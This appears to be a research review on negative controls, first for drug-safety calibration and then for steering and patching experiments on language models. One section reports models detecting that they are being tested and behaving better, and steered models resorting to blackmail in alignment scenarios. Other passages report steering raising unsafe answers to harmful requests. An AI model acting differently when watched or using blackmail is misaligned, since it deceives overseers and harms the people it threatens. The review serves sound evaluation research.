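This is an extreme case, since nobody has shown that a real drug was unbiased in a design that made most other drugs look harmful, and many panels have much milder bias. In *Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones*, which studied a class of antibiotics, the exposure controls had average rate ratios of 1.18, 1.21 and 1.31 in three databases. And both bleeding designs fail the later EASE threshold.

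The celecoxib panel doesn't fully address the critics' example either, because it consists of outcome controls, while the worry about new drugs concerns exposure controls. Schuemie and colleagues reasonably suggest using outcome controls for a new drug, since every control then involves the drug itself. But we must then assume instead that the bias for ingrown nails and hay fever is informative about the bias for bleeding.

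Negative controls may show little bias because the design has removed confounding for every outcome, or only because they lack the confounder that biases the target. In the second case, calibration would leave a false result almost unchanged. According to the reply, researchers can be confident that the calibrated p-value is about right when the controls show little bias, but that follows only in the first case.

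### Simulations with badly matched controls

In a simulation, researchers know the true effect and can choose which biases the controls share with the target. *Big data, observational research and P-value* (Veronesi, Grassi and colleagues, 2019) simulated cohort studies in which about half of the people took part. A hidden trait affected both participation and the risk of the outcome. The exposure under study was correlated with this trait at 0.2 but did not affect the outcome.

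In one version, the controls' correlations with the trait lay between 0 and 0.3, so their biases pointed in the same direction as the target's. In the other, the correlations ran from −0.3 to 0.3, and the biases pointed both ways. The following results are for the setting with the most bias, 10,000 participants and ten negative controls:

| | False positives | Average bias | Average standard error |
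|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, ordinary | 42.5% | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| Same direction, calibrated | 3.0% | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| Both directions, ordinary | 41.5% | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| Both directions, calibrated | 6.5% | 0.045 | 0.056 |

Calibration controlled false positives in both versions. When the biases shared a direction, it removed about four-fifths of the average bias. When they didn't, it left nearly all of the bias in place and controlled false positives by doubling the standard error. Across all settings of the second version, the calibrated false positive rate stayed between 2% and 7.5%. This supports the argument that a wide panel protects against errors, but the test was mild because the target's correlation of 0.2 was always within the range the controls covered.

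Veronesi and colleagues also tried the method on a real cohort of 6,976 Italians. As negative controls, they used 21 blood markers that an oncologist had identified as having no known link to cancer deaths. In the ordinary analysis, 15 of the 21 were significantly associated with cancer deaths, compared with one in the leave-one-out check. But of the six markers with a known link that the ordinary analysis had detected, only three remained significant after calibration.

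A more severe test comes from Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*. They ran 500 simulations per scenario, each with 50,000 people, ten measured confounders, a yes-or-no treatment and a yes-or-no outcome. The usual analysis weighted people by their estimated probability of treatment. The researchers then introduced four kinds of bias:

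- a confounder missing from the data
- a wrong model, which left out either a squared term or an interaction between two confounders
- a lack of positivity, meaning that some kinds of people had almost no chance of receiving one of the treatments
- errors in the measurement of a confounder

The calibration used five negative controls and positive controls made from them. In the ideal case, the confounders affected the controls exactly as they affected the target. In a more realistic case, the same confounders affected the controls, but with randomly chosen strengths. In the third case, the controls were unsuitable because the source of the bias affected only the target. The table gives the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true effect, before and after calibration.

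| Source of bias | Identical confounding | Random strengths | Unsuitable controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing confounder | 31 → 79 | 31 → 91 | 31 → 36 |
| Missing squared term | 75 → 99 | 72 → 99 | 74 → 82 |
| Missing interaction | 96 → 87 | 94 → 98 | 94 → 96 |
| Lack of positivity | 94 → 96 | 94 → 94 | 95 → 96 |
| Measurement error | 95 → 96 | 95 → 96 | not tested |

Coverage improved in eight of the ten cases with suitable controls. Several of these gains were tiny because the ordinary intervals already had close to 95% coverage, so the main evidence is in the first two rows. In those rows, calibration improved coverage a great deal when the controls shared the source of bias, even if the strength of that bias varied.

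Much of the gain came from wider intervals. With a missing confounder of random strength, the average width on the log scale rose from 0.10 to 0.50. With a missing squared term, it rose from 0.11 to 0.62, and the intervals' 99% coverage suggests they were wider than necessary. Calibration was less reliable at moving the point estimate closer to the truth. With suitable controls, the average size of the bias fell in eight of ten cases, but it rose slightly for the squared term and for lack of positivity when the strengths were random.

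The top right entry, where the missing confounder affected only the target, matters most for the dispute. Calibration raised coverage of the true effect only from 31% to 36%, and average interval width only from 0.10 to 0.13. The missing confounder did not bias the controls, so calibration made almost no correction. A leave-one-out check would not have revealed the problem, because the controls agreed with each other. Hwang and colleagues correctly describe the improved coverage as a small benefit of even unsuitable controls, but a researcher who took these for 95% intervals would be badly misled.

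Using 30 negative controls instead of five changed coverage by at most six percentage points. With the missing confounder and unsuitable controls, coverage rose by one point, because adding unsuitable controls gives a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

Calibrating with negative controls alone usually did worse than adding the synthetic positive controls, giving lower coverage in nine of the ten suitable cases. In the worst case, a missing interaction with identical confounding, coverage was 52 points lower, at about 35%, compared with 96% without calibration. Calibration can therefore make a good interval worse, even when the controls match the target well.

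### Panels in which some controls are invalid

Besides being wrong for the target, a panel can contain a few controls that don't belong with the others, for example because a supposedly harmless drug does affect the outcome. In 2014, Schuemie and colleagues dealt with this by hand, repeating their analysis without six suspect drugs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, including Schuemie, propose a statistical solution in *The Fine Art of Tolerance* (2025).

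They replace the single normal distribution with a mixture of two. A share π of the controls is valid and has biases from N(μ₁, σ₁²), while the rest come from N(μ₂, σ₂²). With the standard error τ_i added as before, the probability density of a control's estimate is

f(y_i) = π · N(y_i | μ₁, σ₁² + τ_i²) + (1 − π) · N(y_i | μ₂, σ₂² + τ_i²)

The controls are not labeled in advance, so the expectation–maximization algorithm starts from a guess at the five parameters and computes the probability that each control is valid. It then re-estimates the parameters, weighting each control by these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. The calibrated p-value uses the usual formula with only μ₁ and σ₁.

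Suppose four fifths of a panel are valid controls with a mean bias of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the other fifth have a mean bias of 0.8 with the same spread. A single normal distribution fitted to the whole panel would have a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.38. In a very large study, a drug would then need a ratio of about 2.5 to count as harmful, compared with about 1.5 if it were judged against the valid controls alone.

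Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated panels of 100, 200 and 300 controls, of which 70%, 80% or 90% were valid. The means of the two groups were 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 apart. Over 1,000 repetitions per scenario, the mixture kept the false positive rate at about 5% in most scenarios. The single normal often failed to do so in those scenarios, and it detected fewer real effects. They then used hospital records to compare two classes of diabetes drug, GLP-1 receptor agonists and DPP-4 inhibitors, on six cardiovascular outcomes. The mixture gave narrower intervals than the single normal for most outcomes.

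The simulations favored the method because the researchers generated the data from the same two-group model they fitted. The panels were also much larger than those in the 2014 drug analyses, which had 34 or 46 negative controls, or in the Italian cohort, which had 21. If 20% of a panel of 40 is invalid, only eight controls are left to estimate the second distribution. Zhang (2025), presenting the work under the same title, also states that more than half of the controls must be valid. Without this rule, there would be no way to tell from the data which group to trust. The researchers recommend reconsidering the choice of controls when the estimate of π is low, and checking how robust the results are when it is close to 0.5.

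A deeper problem is that the definition of "invalid" covers controls with unusual confounding or measurement error, as well as those that depart from the null for other reasons. The original method needs controls with unusual confounding and no causal effect, because they show how large the bias can get. Only controls with a real effect should be excluded. The fitted mixture can't separate the two kinds, since both produce estimates far from the majority.

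If the target shares the minority's bias, discarding that minority makes a false positive more likely. In the made-up panel, a harmless drug with a bias of 0.8 would have a calibrated statistic of 4.0 under the mixture, which would look like overwhelming evidence of an effect. Under the contaminated single normal, the statistic would be 1.7, with a p-value of 0.09. Researchers therefore need outside evidence, such as pharmacology, to decide whether the outlying controls have real effects before using a model that discards them.

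### Why the controls can't settle the question

Both sides accept that ordinary p-values can be much too small when a study is biased, and that calibration makes real effects harder to detect. They disagree about how often a real target's bias lies outside the range of its controls. Simulations can show the consequences of such a mismatch but not how common it is.

We can't determine sertraline's bias from the control estimates alone either. The drug's log odds ratio of 0.79 could be all bias, all effect, or any mixture of the two. Even a perfect fit to the other drugs doesn't rule out any of these possibilities unless we assume that sertraline's bias resembles theirs.

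Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen also discuss a different approach, which uses an outcome control to estimate the confounding and subtract it. Bots and colleagues explain that the control must share the target's measured and unmeasured confounders. Schuemie and colleagues object that the control's bias must match the target's in both structure and size, which is a stronger assumption than their own and just as impossible to verify.

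Researchers can still look for evidence that exchangeability fails. If older drugs in the panel have larger biases than recent ones, a new drug isn't exchangeable with the panel as a whole, and researchers should compare it with the recent drugs or model the trend. Finding no such pattern is only mildly reassuring, because the new drug may differ from all the controls in some way no one recorded.

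They can also work out how unusual the target's bias would have to be to change the conclusion. Isoniazid had a log estimate of 1.39 with a standard error of 0.20. A bias of about 1.0, a ratio of 2.7, would bring the lower end of its ordinary 95% interval down to zero effect. That bias is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean of its controls. Someone who knows how doctors prescribe isoniazid can judge whether so large a bias is plausible, which is easier than judging exchangeability in the abstract. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen similarly favor describing random and systematic error separately, because readers learn more about the uncertainty that way than from one combined number. If a paper gives the ordinary interval and the distribution of the controls alongside the calibrated p-value, a reader who doubts exchangeability can still use the results.

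## What systematic error is there in patching and steering experiments?

In drug studies, confounding arises because nobody assigns the drugs at random. Researchers who steer a language model run each prompt with and without the intervention and change nothing else, so no trait of a prompt can influence whether it gets the intervention. This rules out confounding, so a critic could reasonably say that the drug-safety method has no bias to correct here.

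### The total effect and the specific effect

The critic is right about the total effect. Let Y_i(0) be the behavior metric for prompt i in the unmodified model, and Y_i(v) the metric when the researcher adds a vector v. The total effect is

T(v) = average over prompts of [ Y_i(v) − Y_i(0) ]

If the metric is accurate, the estimate converges to the true T(v) as the number of prompts grows. The claim "adding this vector at this layer lowers refusal on prompts like these" therefore needs no negative controls.

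Safety claims usually go further. "This direction controls refusal" credits the change to the concept that the direction is said to represent. Adding any large vector might have changed refusal somewhat, and that part of the change is no evidence about the concept. The specific effect S(v) is what remains after subtracting N(v), the effect that a comparable but irrelevant intervention would have had:

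T(v) = S(v) + N(v)

A researcher who reports T(v) as S(v) is off by N(v), however many prompts they use. Suppose steering changes the refusal metric by −3.6, with a standard error of 0.2 from 100 prompts, and irrelevant vectors of the same length would change it by −1.5. The specific effect is then −2.1.

Randomized trials in medicine have the same problem. If one group takes a pill and the other takes nothing, random assignment rules out confounding, but the difference in outcomes still includes the effect of taking any pill at all, so trials use placebos.

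The comparison with drug safety therefore holds in a modified form, with N(v) as the systematic error. Nobody can observe N(v) for the target direction, just as nobody can observe sertraline's bias. The value of N(v) also depends on which interventions count as comparable. The equation is a definition and doesn't describe how the model works. For example, if steering garbles every answer, the model has no behavior left for the concept to affect, so the equation's two parts don't simply add up.

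### Where nonspecific effects come from

The most obvious source of systematic error is general disruption. Jung and colleagues wanted to steer stories toward more changes in the relations between characters, and first ran a pilot on two models with 30 stories per condition. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, adding their vector at a strength of 8 lowered the share of such events by 11.7 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 13.9. At a strength of 16, both lowered it by 23.7 points, because all 60 stories had degenerated into text without any events, which the researchers scored as zero. Someone who had only subtracted the vector would have seen a large, highly significant change in the predicted direction.

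Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very unequally. The target vector made Gemma's stories degenerate, but a random vector of the same length did not. Comparing only these two would have made the concept seem responsible for the whole collapse. The target vector may instead have caused it by pushing activations outside their normal range. Gemma's activations hardly varied along the target direction, with a standard deviation of only 0.045, so a push of 16 standard deviations had a length of 0.72. Activations probably vary more along most other directions, so a random vector of that length may have left them within their usual range.

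A long vector can also do damage through normalization. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, describe how many current models rescale an activation h before each attention and MLP block:

h̄ = g ⊙ h / RMS(h)

Here RMS(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h, and g is a fixed list of scaling factors, one for each entry. If the activation has length n and the researcher adds a vector of length a at right angles to it, the new length is √(n² + a²). The rescaling multiplies everything the activation already contained by n/√(n² + a²). When a equals n, this factor is 0.71, so even a meaningless vector weakens every existing feature by 29%.

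Vu and Nguyen also found that activations grow longer from layer to layer, so the same vector is relatively larger in an early layer. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) added vectors of fixed length to Qwen3-4B, a small open model, one layer at a time. The text often degenerated when they intervened in the early layers, which fits Vu and Nguyen's finding.

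In activation patching, the copied activation comes from a real run, so by itself it is within the normal range. But the rest of the model is processing a different prompt, and the combination may never occur naturally. Patching also copies every difference between the two prompts at that site, including ones the researcher did not intend. We can't measure the size of these errors with steering experiments, because a steering vector disturbs the model in a different way.

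The procedure for fitting a vector is another source of error. Itai and colleagues studied abstention, or declining to answer because a question is ambiguous, is about something the model can't know, or is harmful. They built two vectors for each type. One came from matched pairs, such as a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the same question about an invented novel. The other came from separate data sets, which also differ in style and subject. When scaled to the same length, the matched vectors changed abstention more for all three types. Every test question came from the matched construction, which may have favored them. Still, vectors with the same label had different effects, so the label alone can't explain what a vector does.

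In that experiment, the irrelevant differences between data sets seem to have weakened the vector, but in others they could strengthen it. Selection is more likely to inflate the effect, because researchers tend to keep the direction, layer and strength that work best on validation prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did. The best of many irrelevant directions would also look better than a typical one, so comparing v with a single unselected vector understates N(v).

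Finally, automated judges make mistakes. Suppose a judge recognizes a share s of true refusals and wrongly counts a share f of other answers as refusals. If the true refusal rate is q, the measured rate is

m = s·q + f·(1 − q)

If s and f stay the same under steering, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by (s − f), so it is too small. But steering can also change s and f by changing the text the judge reads. With q = 0.2, s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the measured rate is 23%. If steering leaves refusal unchanged but makes the answers odd enough to raise f to 0.15, the measured rate rises to 31%, so even the total effect is biased.

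Steering can produce text that a simple judge would misclassify. When Vu and Nguyen steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without their safeguard of rotating only some of the activations, it sometimes refused English prompts in Chinese. A judge that searches for English phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count those refusals as compliance. Jung and colleagues had three people check an AI annotator on 30 unsteered stories, and a majority accepted 92% of the events it had identified. Nobody repeated the check on steered stories, which were more likely to contain strange text.

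### Do random directions change behavior?

Jung and colleagues' main experiment, on OLMo 3.1 32B, included a random vector with the same norm as the target vector. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of relationship events compared with no steering.

| Strength | Target added | Target subtracted | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.13 | −24.36 | −6.58 |
| 32 | +26.07 | −32.70 | −7.81 |

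The 95% intervals for the random vector's effect excluded zero at both strengths, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.004 before any correction for multiple tests. If this effect is a fair estimate of N(v), about a quarter of the decrease from subtracting the target at strength 16 was nonspecific. Correcting for the random vector's effect also raises the estimated increase from adding the target, from 17.1 to 23.7 points. Nonspecific effects can therefore make a real effect look smaller as well as larger.

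Jung and colleagues call their single random direction a limited control, and their outcome is a feature of stories, not a safety behavior.

Another check is to compare adding the vector with subtracting it. General disruption should move the outcome in the same direction both times, while the effect of a concept should reverse. The average of the two effects therefore estimates the disruption, and half their difference estimates the part that reverses. For OLMo at a strength of 16, the estimates are −3.6 points for disruption and 20.7 for the part that reverses. For Gemma at a strength of 8, they are −12.8 and 1.1, so almost none of the effect reverses.

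Other experiments found little or no effect from random interventions. Vu and Nguyen steer by rotating activations within a plane. For refusal, the plane contains the refusal direction and a second axis that captures how this direction changes between layers. Rotating within a random plane instead had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models they tested.

The size of the intervention may explain some of this. Rotating an activation within a plane changes only the part that lies in the plane. In a space with d dimensions, a random plane typically contains a fraction √(2/d) of an activation's length. With 4,000 dimensions, that is about 2.2%, so even a half turn moves the activation by about 4.5% of its length. The method also rotates only activations that point toward the chosen direction, which leaves many unchanged. Small changes at every layer can add up, but a plane fitted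 to harmful and harmless prompts presumably contains much more of each activation, so the random rotation was probably a much weaker intervention than the one it was meant to check.

Itai and colleagues gave their random vectors the same lengths as their abstention vectors. The random vectors caused no clear, systematic change in abstention at any layer or strength. They took this as evidence that a vector's direction mattered, not just its length. This is reasonable evidence against a large effect from length alone, but it doesn't rule out errors from how they fitted the abstention vectors.

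It doesn't rule out moderate random effects either. Each abstention rate came from a single run on 128 questions. Near 50%, the standard error is about 4.4 points for one rate and about 6.3 for the difference between two independent rates. A shift like the −6.58 in the story experiment could easily go unnoticed at a single layer and strength, although a consistent shift across many layers would have been easier to see. The unsteered model also already declined every harmful request, so a random vector could not have increased that rate.

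### Vectors for unrelated traits

Vectors built from real prompts, like random vectors, can be irrelevant to the behavior under study. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and hallucination in six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They chose traits without an explicit link to refusal, then measured how often the steered models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

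The rate changed in all six models, typically by less than 15 percentage points, though some changes were much larger. For example, steering the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42%. The direction of the change wasn't always intuitive. Steering toward openness generally made models less safe, but steering toward coordination with other AI systems made them safer. The judge had a separate category for incomprehensible answers, so the increases are unlikely to come from garbled text that it mistook for unsafe advice.

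Li and colleagues then asked whether the trait vectors contained some of the refusal direction. They compared each vector's effect with its cosine similarity to that direction, which measures overlap from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). For harmful requests in adversarial wording, overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but 2% in the smallest. Removing the overlapping part from the vectors consistently reduced their effect on safety, which supports a causal explanation.

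This makes the trait vectors hard to interpret as evidence of systematic error. The overlap is an error if the claim is that the self-awareness vector changes refusal because self-awareness controls refusal, since a different component of the vector caused the change. The same result supports the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal. Anyone who used these vectors as negative controls for the refusal direction would overestimate the nonspecific effect, because the controls would include part of the real effect.

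Conversely, a vector aimed at a safety behavior can change other behaviors. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *SteeringControl*, to measure this. When researchers steer a model to reduce bias, harmful output or hallucination, the benchmark measures both the targeted behavior and secondary behaviors such as sycophancy and moral judgment.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

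Nonspecific effects matter most when a safety assessment depends on steering. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result, so good behavior in a test is weak evidence about behavior in real use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tried to address this by using steering to suppress evaluation awareness and then repeating its alignment tests.

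*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors, some of them built from contrasting statements that a scenario was fictional or real. Steering with such vectors made the model say less often that it was being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* tested the idea in a case where the answer was known, using a model trained to behave differently during evaluation, for example by adding type hints to its Python code. A steering vector made that model act during evaluation as if it were deployed. This shows that the technique can work, but not that every behavior it reveals in another model comes from lower evaluation awareness.

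Anthropic included random controls in its steering experiments on Claude Opus 4.6, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing a vector for "Testing vs. Conversation" moderately increased misaligned behavior and made the model mention less often that it was being tested. The other evaluation-awareness vectors and the random controls had "substantially smaller effects" on both.

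The comparison favors a specific effect, but the highlighted vector had the largest effect of several, so it would be fairer to compare it with the largest of several random controls than with a typical one. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model that interprets another model's activations, to estimate awareness that Claude didn't mention. According to a passage Ivanov quotes, steering substantially reduced this estimate in a test where the model could resort to blackmail. The vector thus seems to have affected its intended target, though it could also have changed the behavior in some other way.

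The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, repeated the approach on GLM-5, a model with public weights. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the team steered all layers at once and measured blackmail in the same kind of scenario. One control vector, made from the contrast between placing a book on the bottom shelf and placing it on the top shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector intended to suppress evaluation awareness.

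The model typically resorted to blackmail when the team steered it toward the bottom shelf, but when they steered it toward the top shelf, it often wrote that it was being tested and did not blackmail anyone. An effect that reverses with the sign of the vector can therefore come from a contrast unrelated to the behavior, so checking both signs is not enough to establish a specific effect. General disruption is also unlikely to explain the results, because the team used math and tool-use tests to check that steering hadn't badly damaged the model.

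Smith's article is AI-generated and gives neither blackmail rates nor sample sizes, so we can't tell from it how closely the two effects matched. The result also doesn't prove that Anthropic's finding was spurious. The institute's team still thought Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real changes in behavior under evaluation, but wanted more work before anyone relied on them.

If other control vectors behave like the bookshelf one, their average effect could be close to zero while individual vectors have large effects in either direction. In the drug-safety model, this would mean a small μ and a large σ, as in the isoniazid study. An average control effect near zero would then be little help in judging whether the target's effect is unusual.

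### Why do some controls have an effect and others not?

No experiment compares these cases under the same conditions, but geometry probably explains part of the difference. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d. Qwen3-4B has 2,560 dimensions, which gives 0.02, the value Itai and colleagues measured. A random vector of length 16 therefore moves the activation only about 0.3 along the abstention direction, while the abstention vector, at the same length, moves it 16.

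Unlike a random vector, a vector built from real prompts points in directions along which the model's activations vary, and it can overlap with refusal or evaluation awareness even when the prompts are about something else. This could explain why the results for Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 differ, if Anthropic's random controls were random vectors rather than vectors from unrelated sentences. The models differ too, so the type of control may not be the whole explanation.

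The number of prompts used to build a vector could also matter. If a researcher subtracts the activations for one sentence from those for another, every incidental difference between the two remains in the vector. Averaging over many varied pairs removes many of these differences, but not those that all the pairs share. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* used 270 prompt pairs to build a vector that contrasts an automated grader with a human one. Steering toward the automated grader made a model behave worse in scenarios involving murder and corporate espionage.

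*Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* also tests a vector built from the contrast between a human grader and no mention of a grader. Steering away from the human grader with this vector did not produce such misalignment. This control is more demanding than a random vector because both grading vectors come from statements about grading and probably share many incidental features. The result makes a general effect of grading language less likely, though it comes from only one vector.

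The nonspecific effect also depends on the behavior being measured. A long story or a blackmail scenario gives the model many points at which a small perturbation can change what follows, while a refusal often depends on the first few words. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request may also need a large perturbation before its refusal rate changes. A random vector that has no effect on refusal could still change blackmail in the same model, so researchers can't assume that an estimate of the nonspecific effect for one behavior holds for another.

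## What can serve as a negative control for a claim about a safety behavior?

Both kinds of negative control from drug safety have a counterpart in steering. In a test of whether a direction controls refusal, the direction corresponds to the drug and refusal to the outcome. For an exposure control, the researcher steers with a vector that has nothing to do with refusal and measures refusal. In activation patching, the researcher can patch another site in the model or copy an irrelevant activation into the same site. For an outcome control, the researcher steers with the refusal direction but measures a different behavior, such as preferring an immediate reward to a later one.

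Outcome controls use the target vector itself, so they share its length and any flaws in how the researcher built it. Their weakness is that effects on different behaviors are hard to compare. Drug researchers can compare effects on ingrown nails and gut bleeding on one scale, the log ratio. Shifts in a language model's log-odds are less comparable, even though they also share a scale, because the layer under study may strongly affect one behavior and hardly affect another. The same disturbance can therefore produce very different shifts.

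Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measured effects of this kind for another purpose. Raj built vectors for seven behaviors, including refusal, sycophancy and acceptance of correction, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj steered each model with each vector at seven depths and measured the other six behaviors, which gave 1,176 measurements. The score was the probability the model gave to whichever of two answers matched the behavior. It changed by 0.036 on average at the most sensitive depth and by 0.006 to 0.016 at the others. The changes tended to go in the direction that the vectors' cosine similarity predicted (rank correlation 0.29), so they are not all bias. Some pairs of behaviors are probably related and make poor outcome controls for each other.

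### The drug-safety criteria

Schuemie lists five criteria that the OHDSI network uses to choose negative controls. The most basic is that the exposure should not cause the outcome, even indirectly. His example of an indirect cause is a drug that leads to heart disease by raising blood pressure. For a direction, this criterion has to rule out only specific effects. A control vector may change refusal by disrupting the model, since the control should measure that disruption, but not through a concept connected to refusal. A vector for "this is a test" would fail the criterion, because a model may refuse more when it represents a prompt as a test.

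Schuemie also warns that a lack of evidence for an effect means little unless someone has looked for one. OHDSI searches the literature, product labels and side-effect reports for candidate controls, then reviews them by hand. Steering vectors have no such literature. Nobody had a reason to suspect that a vector about bookshelves would change the rate of blackmail until the UK AI Security Institute tried it. So researchers have to choose controls by their meaning, and they will sometimes be wrong about what a vector contains.

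The exposure should also not prevent or treat the outcome. For vectors, the previous criterion already covers this, because subtracting a vector that causes refusal prevents refusal.

A control should also occur often enough in the data. In steering experiments, researchers can run as many prompts as their budget allows, so the model's behavior before steering matters more than the sample size. If the model already refuses every harmful request, no control can raise the refusal rate, however biased the experiment is. Likewise, removing a feature that is almost never active has almost no effect on the model.

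Controls should ideally be independent of each other. OHDSI avoids using both "ingrown nail" and "ingrown nail of foot", and a vector about shelves would similarly duplicate one about drawers. Vectors can also be redundant because of their geometry. If a researcher draws 300 vectors from the same eight-dimensional subspace, and effects are roughly proportional to the vectors, then eight numbers determine all 300 effects and the panel contains about as much information as eight controls.

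Finally, a negative control should have some potential for bias. Schuemie's example of a bad control, the last digit of a social security number, has almost none, like the zip code digit in the diet example.

### Are random directions like the last digit of a social security number?

The most common control in steering research is an isotropic direction, one that is equally likely to point any way:

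v = z / ‖z‖, with z ~ N(0, I)

The researcher draws every entry of the vector z from a standard normal distribution and scales z to the length of the target vector. This process uses no prompts, so flaws in prompts can't affect z. In a space with thousands of dimensions, z is also nearly at right angles to any direction the model uses. It resembles the digit in both respects.

Random-direction controls can miss a steering effect's dependence on the answer format. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* measured effects relative to five random directions and varied the answer format. The standardized effect averaged 4.9 with the original format and 0.0 with the reversed one. Changing the random direction moved these averages by less than half a point. A vector built from lettered answers can partly encode the letter instead of its meaning, and random directions don't control for this because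 they aren't built from lettered answers.

Directions that come from the model's own activity also tend to be more disruptive than random directions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a small number of features from a large dictionary. It found that steering with feature directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks in three models, while random directions that distorted the residual stream equally did not.

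*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports a case where the choice of control changes the conclusion. The researchers steered a Qwen model to convert verbs from the present to the past tense. Their vector produced 54% of the effect they got by patching in activations from correct runs at every remaining layer. A random direction of the same length produced 18%, but other structured directions of that length produced 61% to 67%, so the vector looked specific only when compared with the random direction. In a Llama model, the task vector did stand out.

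The comparison with the digit goes too far, because a random vector still disturbs the model's activations. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, that disturbance was enough to change the stories. Random directions can therefore produce an effect through general disruption, but not through errors in the prompts or in how the researcher built the vector, so a panel of random directions alone will usually be too lenient.

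### Recipes that preserve more of the target

A covariance-matched direction comes from a normal distribution with the same covariance Σ as the activations at the site:

v = z / ‖z‖, with z ~ N(0, Σ)

It favors directions along which the model's activations vary, but it still contains no information about the prompts' labels. A principal-subspace direction is a cruder version. The researcher finds the k directions of greatest variation, puts them in a matrix U, and combines them at random:

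v = U a / ‖U a‖, with a ~ N(0, I)

Label-shuffled directions go further and reuse the target's own prompts. Suppose the researcher has n pairs of prompts, and d_i is the activation for the positive member of pair i minus the activation for the negative one. The target is the average of the d_i. A shuffled control flips each pair's label with probability one half:

v = (1/n) Σ ε_i d_i, where each ε_i is +1 or −1

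The prompts, the layer and the averaging all stay the same, and only the consistent label disappears. Luo and colleagues call these sign-randomized directions.

A vector for an unrelated concept is the difference in mean activations between two other sets of prompts, such as formal and informal ones. Unlike a shuffled vector, it represents something coherent that the model may use, which makes it more like the target vector. However, the concept may have a hidden link to the behavior.

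For claims about sparse-autoencoder features, the natural controls are other features from the same dictionary. Removing a feature means subtracting its direction in proportion to its activity, so features that fire more strongly cause larger edits. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) therefore matched controls on how often and how strongly they fired. It labeled each target feature by the kind of token the feature seemed to predict, then tested whether removing a feature hurt predictions of those tokens more than other predictions. Subtracting the damage to other predictions would remove most general disruption. Removal hurt the labeled tokens more for 45% of the targets and 0.5% of the controls. Chance alone should have produced up to 2.5% at the paper's threshold, so these controls showed no sign of systematic error.

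*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each feature that responds to one particular token with five other features of similar activation strength. Removing the single-token features did more damage than removing the matched ones, even among the quarter with the weakest activations, so activation strength alone doesn't explain their effect.

### When a shuffled label reproduces most of the effect

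In *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of how models explain their own answers, Eftekharizadeh (2026) found that the choice of recipe can decide the result. The models received multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the explanation still drew on the model's internal record of the cue.

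One test fitted a direction that encoded which option the expert had named, removed it from the activations, and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the direction moved the probabilities 0.28% as far as changing the cue would have. The effect was tiny, but its confidence interval excluded zero, and it was larger than the effect of a covariance-matched direction in all three repetitions.

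Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the option labels and fitted a direction with the same procedure. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect seems to come from the fitting procedure, not from information about the cue. Scrambling also changed which options the procedure compared with each other, so the control differed from the target in more than cue information.

The study also recorded how much each intervention changed the activations. Ablating a direction subtracts only the activation's component along it, r̂·x, so two directions of length 1 can cause edits of very different sizes. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the scrambled direction removed 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as the target, so the comparison was fair in terms of edit size. The covariance-matched direction removed about 1.9 times as much as the target.

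In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the cue direction passed both comparisons when Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue information instead of erasing it. But it could have passed because the edits along it were almost three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as those along the covariance-matched one.

### Matching by length and by disruption

Researchers who add a vector to a model's activations can give each control vector exactly the same length as the target vector, but vectors of equal length may disrupt the model by different amounts. They can instead match the vectors' effects on unrelated outputs. To do this, they run the model on neutral prompts with and without each vector and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. They usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions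 are identical and grows as they become more different. They then adjust each control's strength until its divergence equals the target's.

Luo and colleagues explain what this achieves with an approximation for small interventions. If c is the strength, v the direction and κ the divergence on neutral prompts, then

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the neutral outputs are to each direction. The change in the behavior score s is about c·vᵀ∇s, where the gradient ∇s is the direction in which the score rises fastest. Solving the first formula for c gives

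Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

Once κ is the same for every vector, the effects differ only in how much each vector changes the behavior relative to how much it disturbs everything else, which is close to what people mean by a specific effect.

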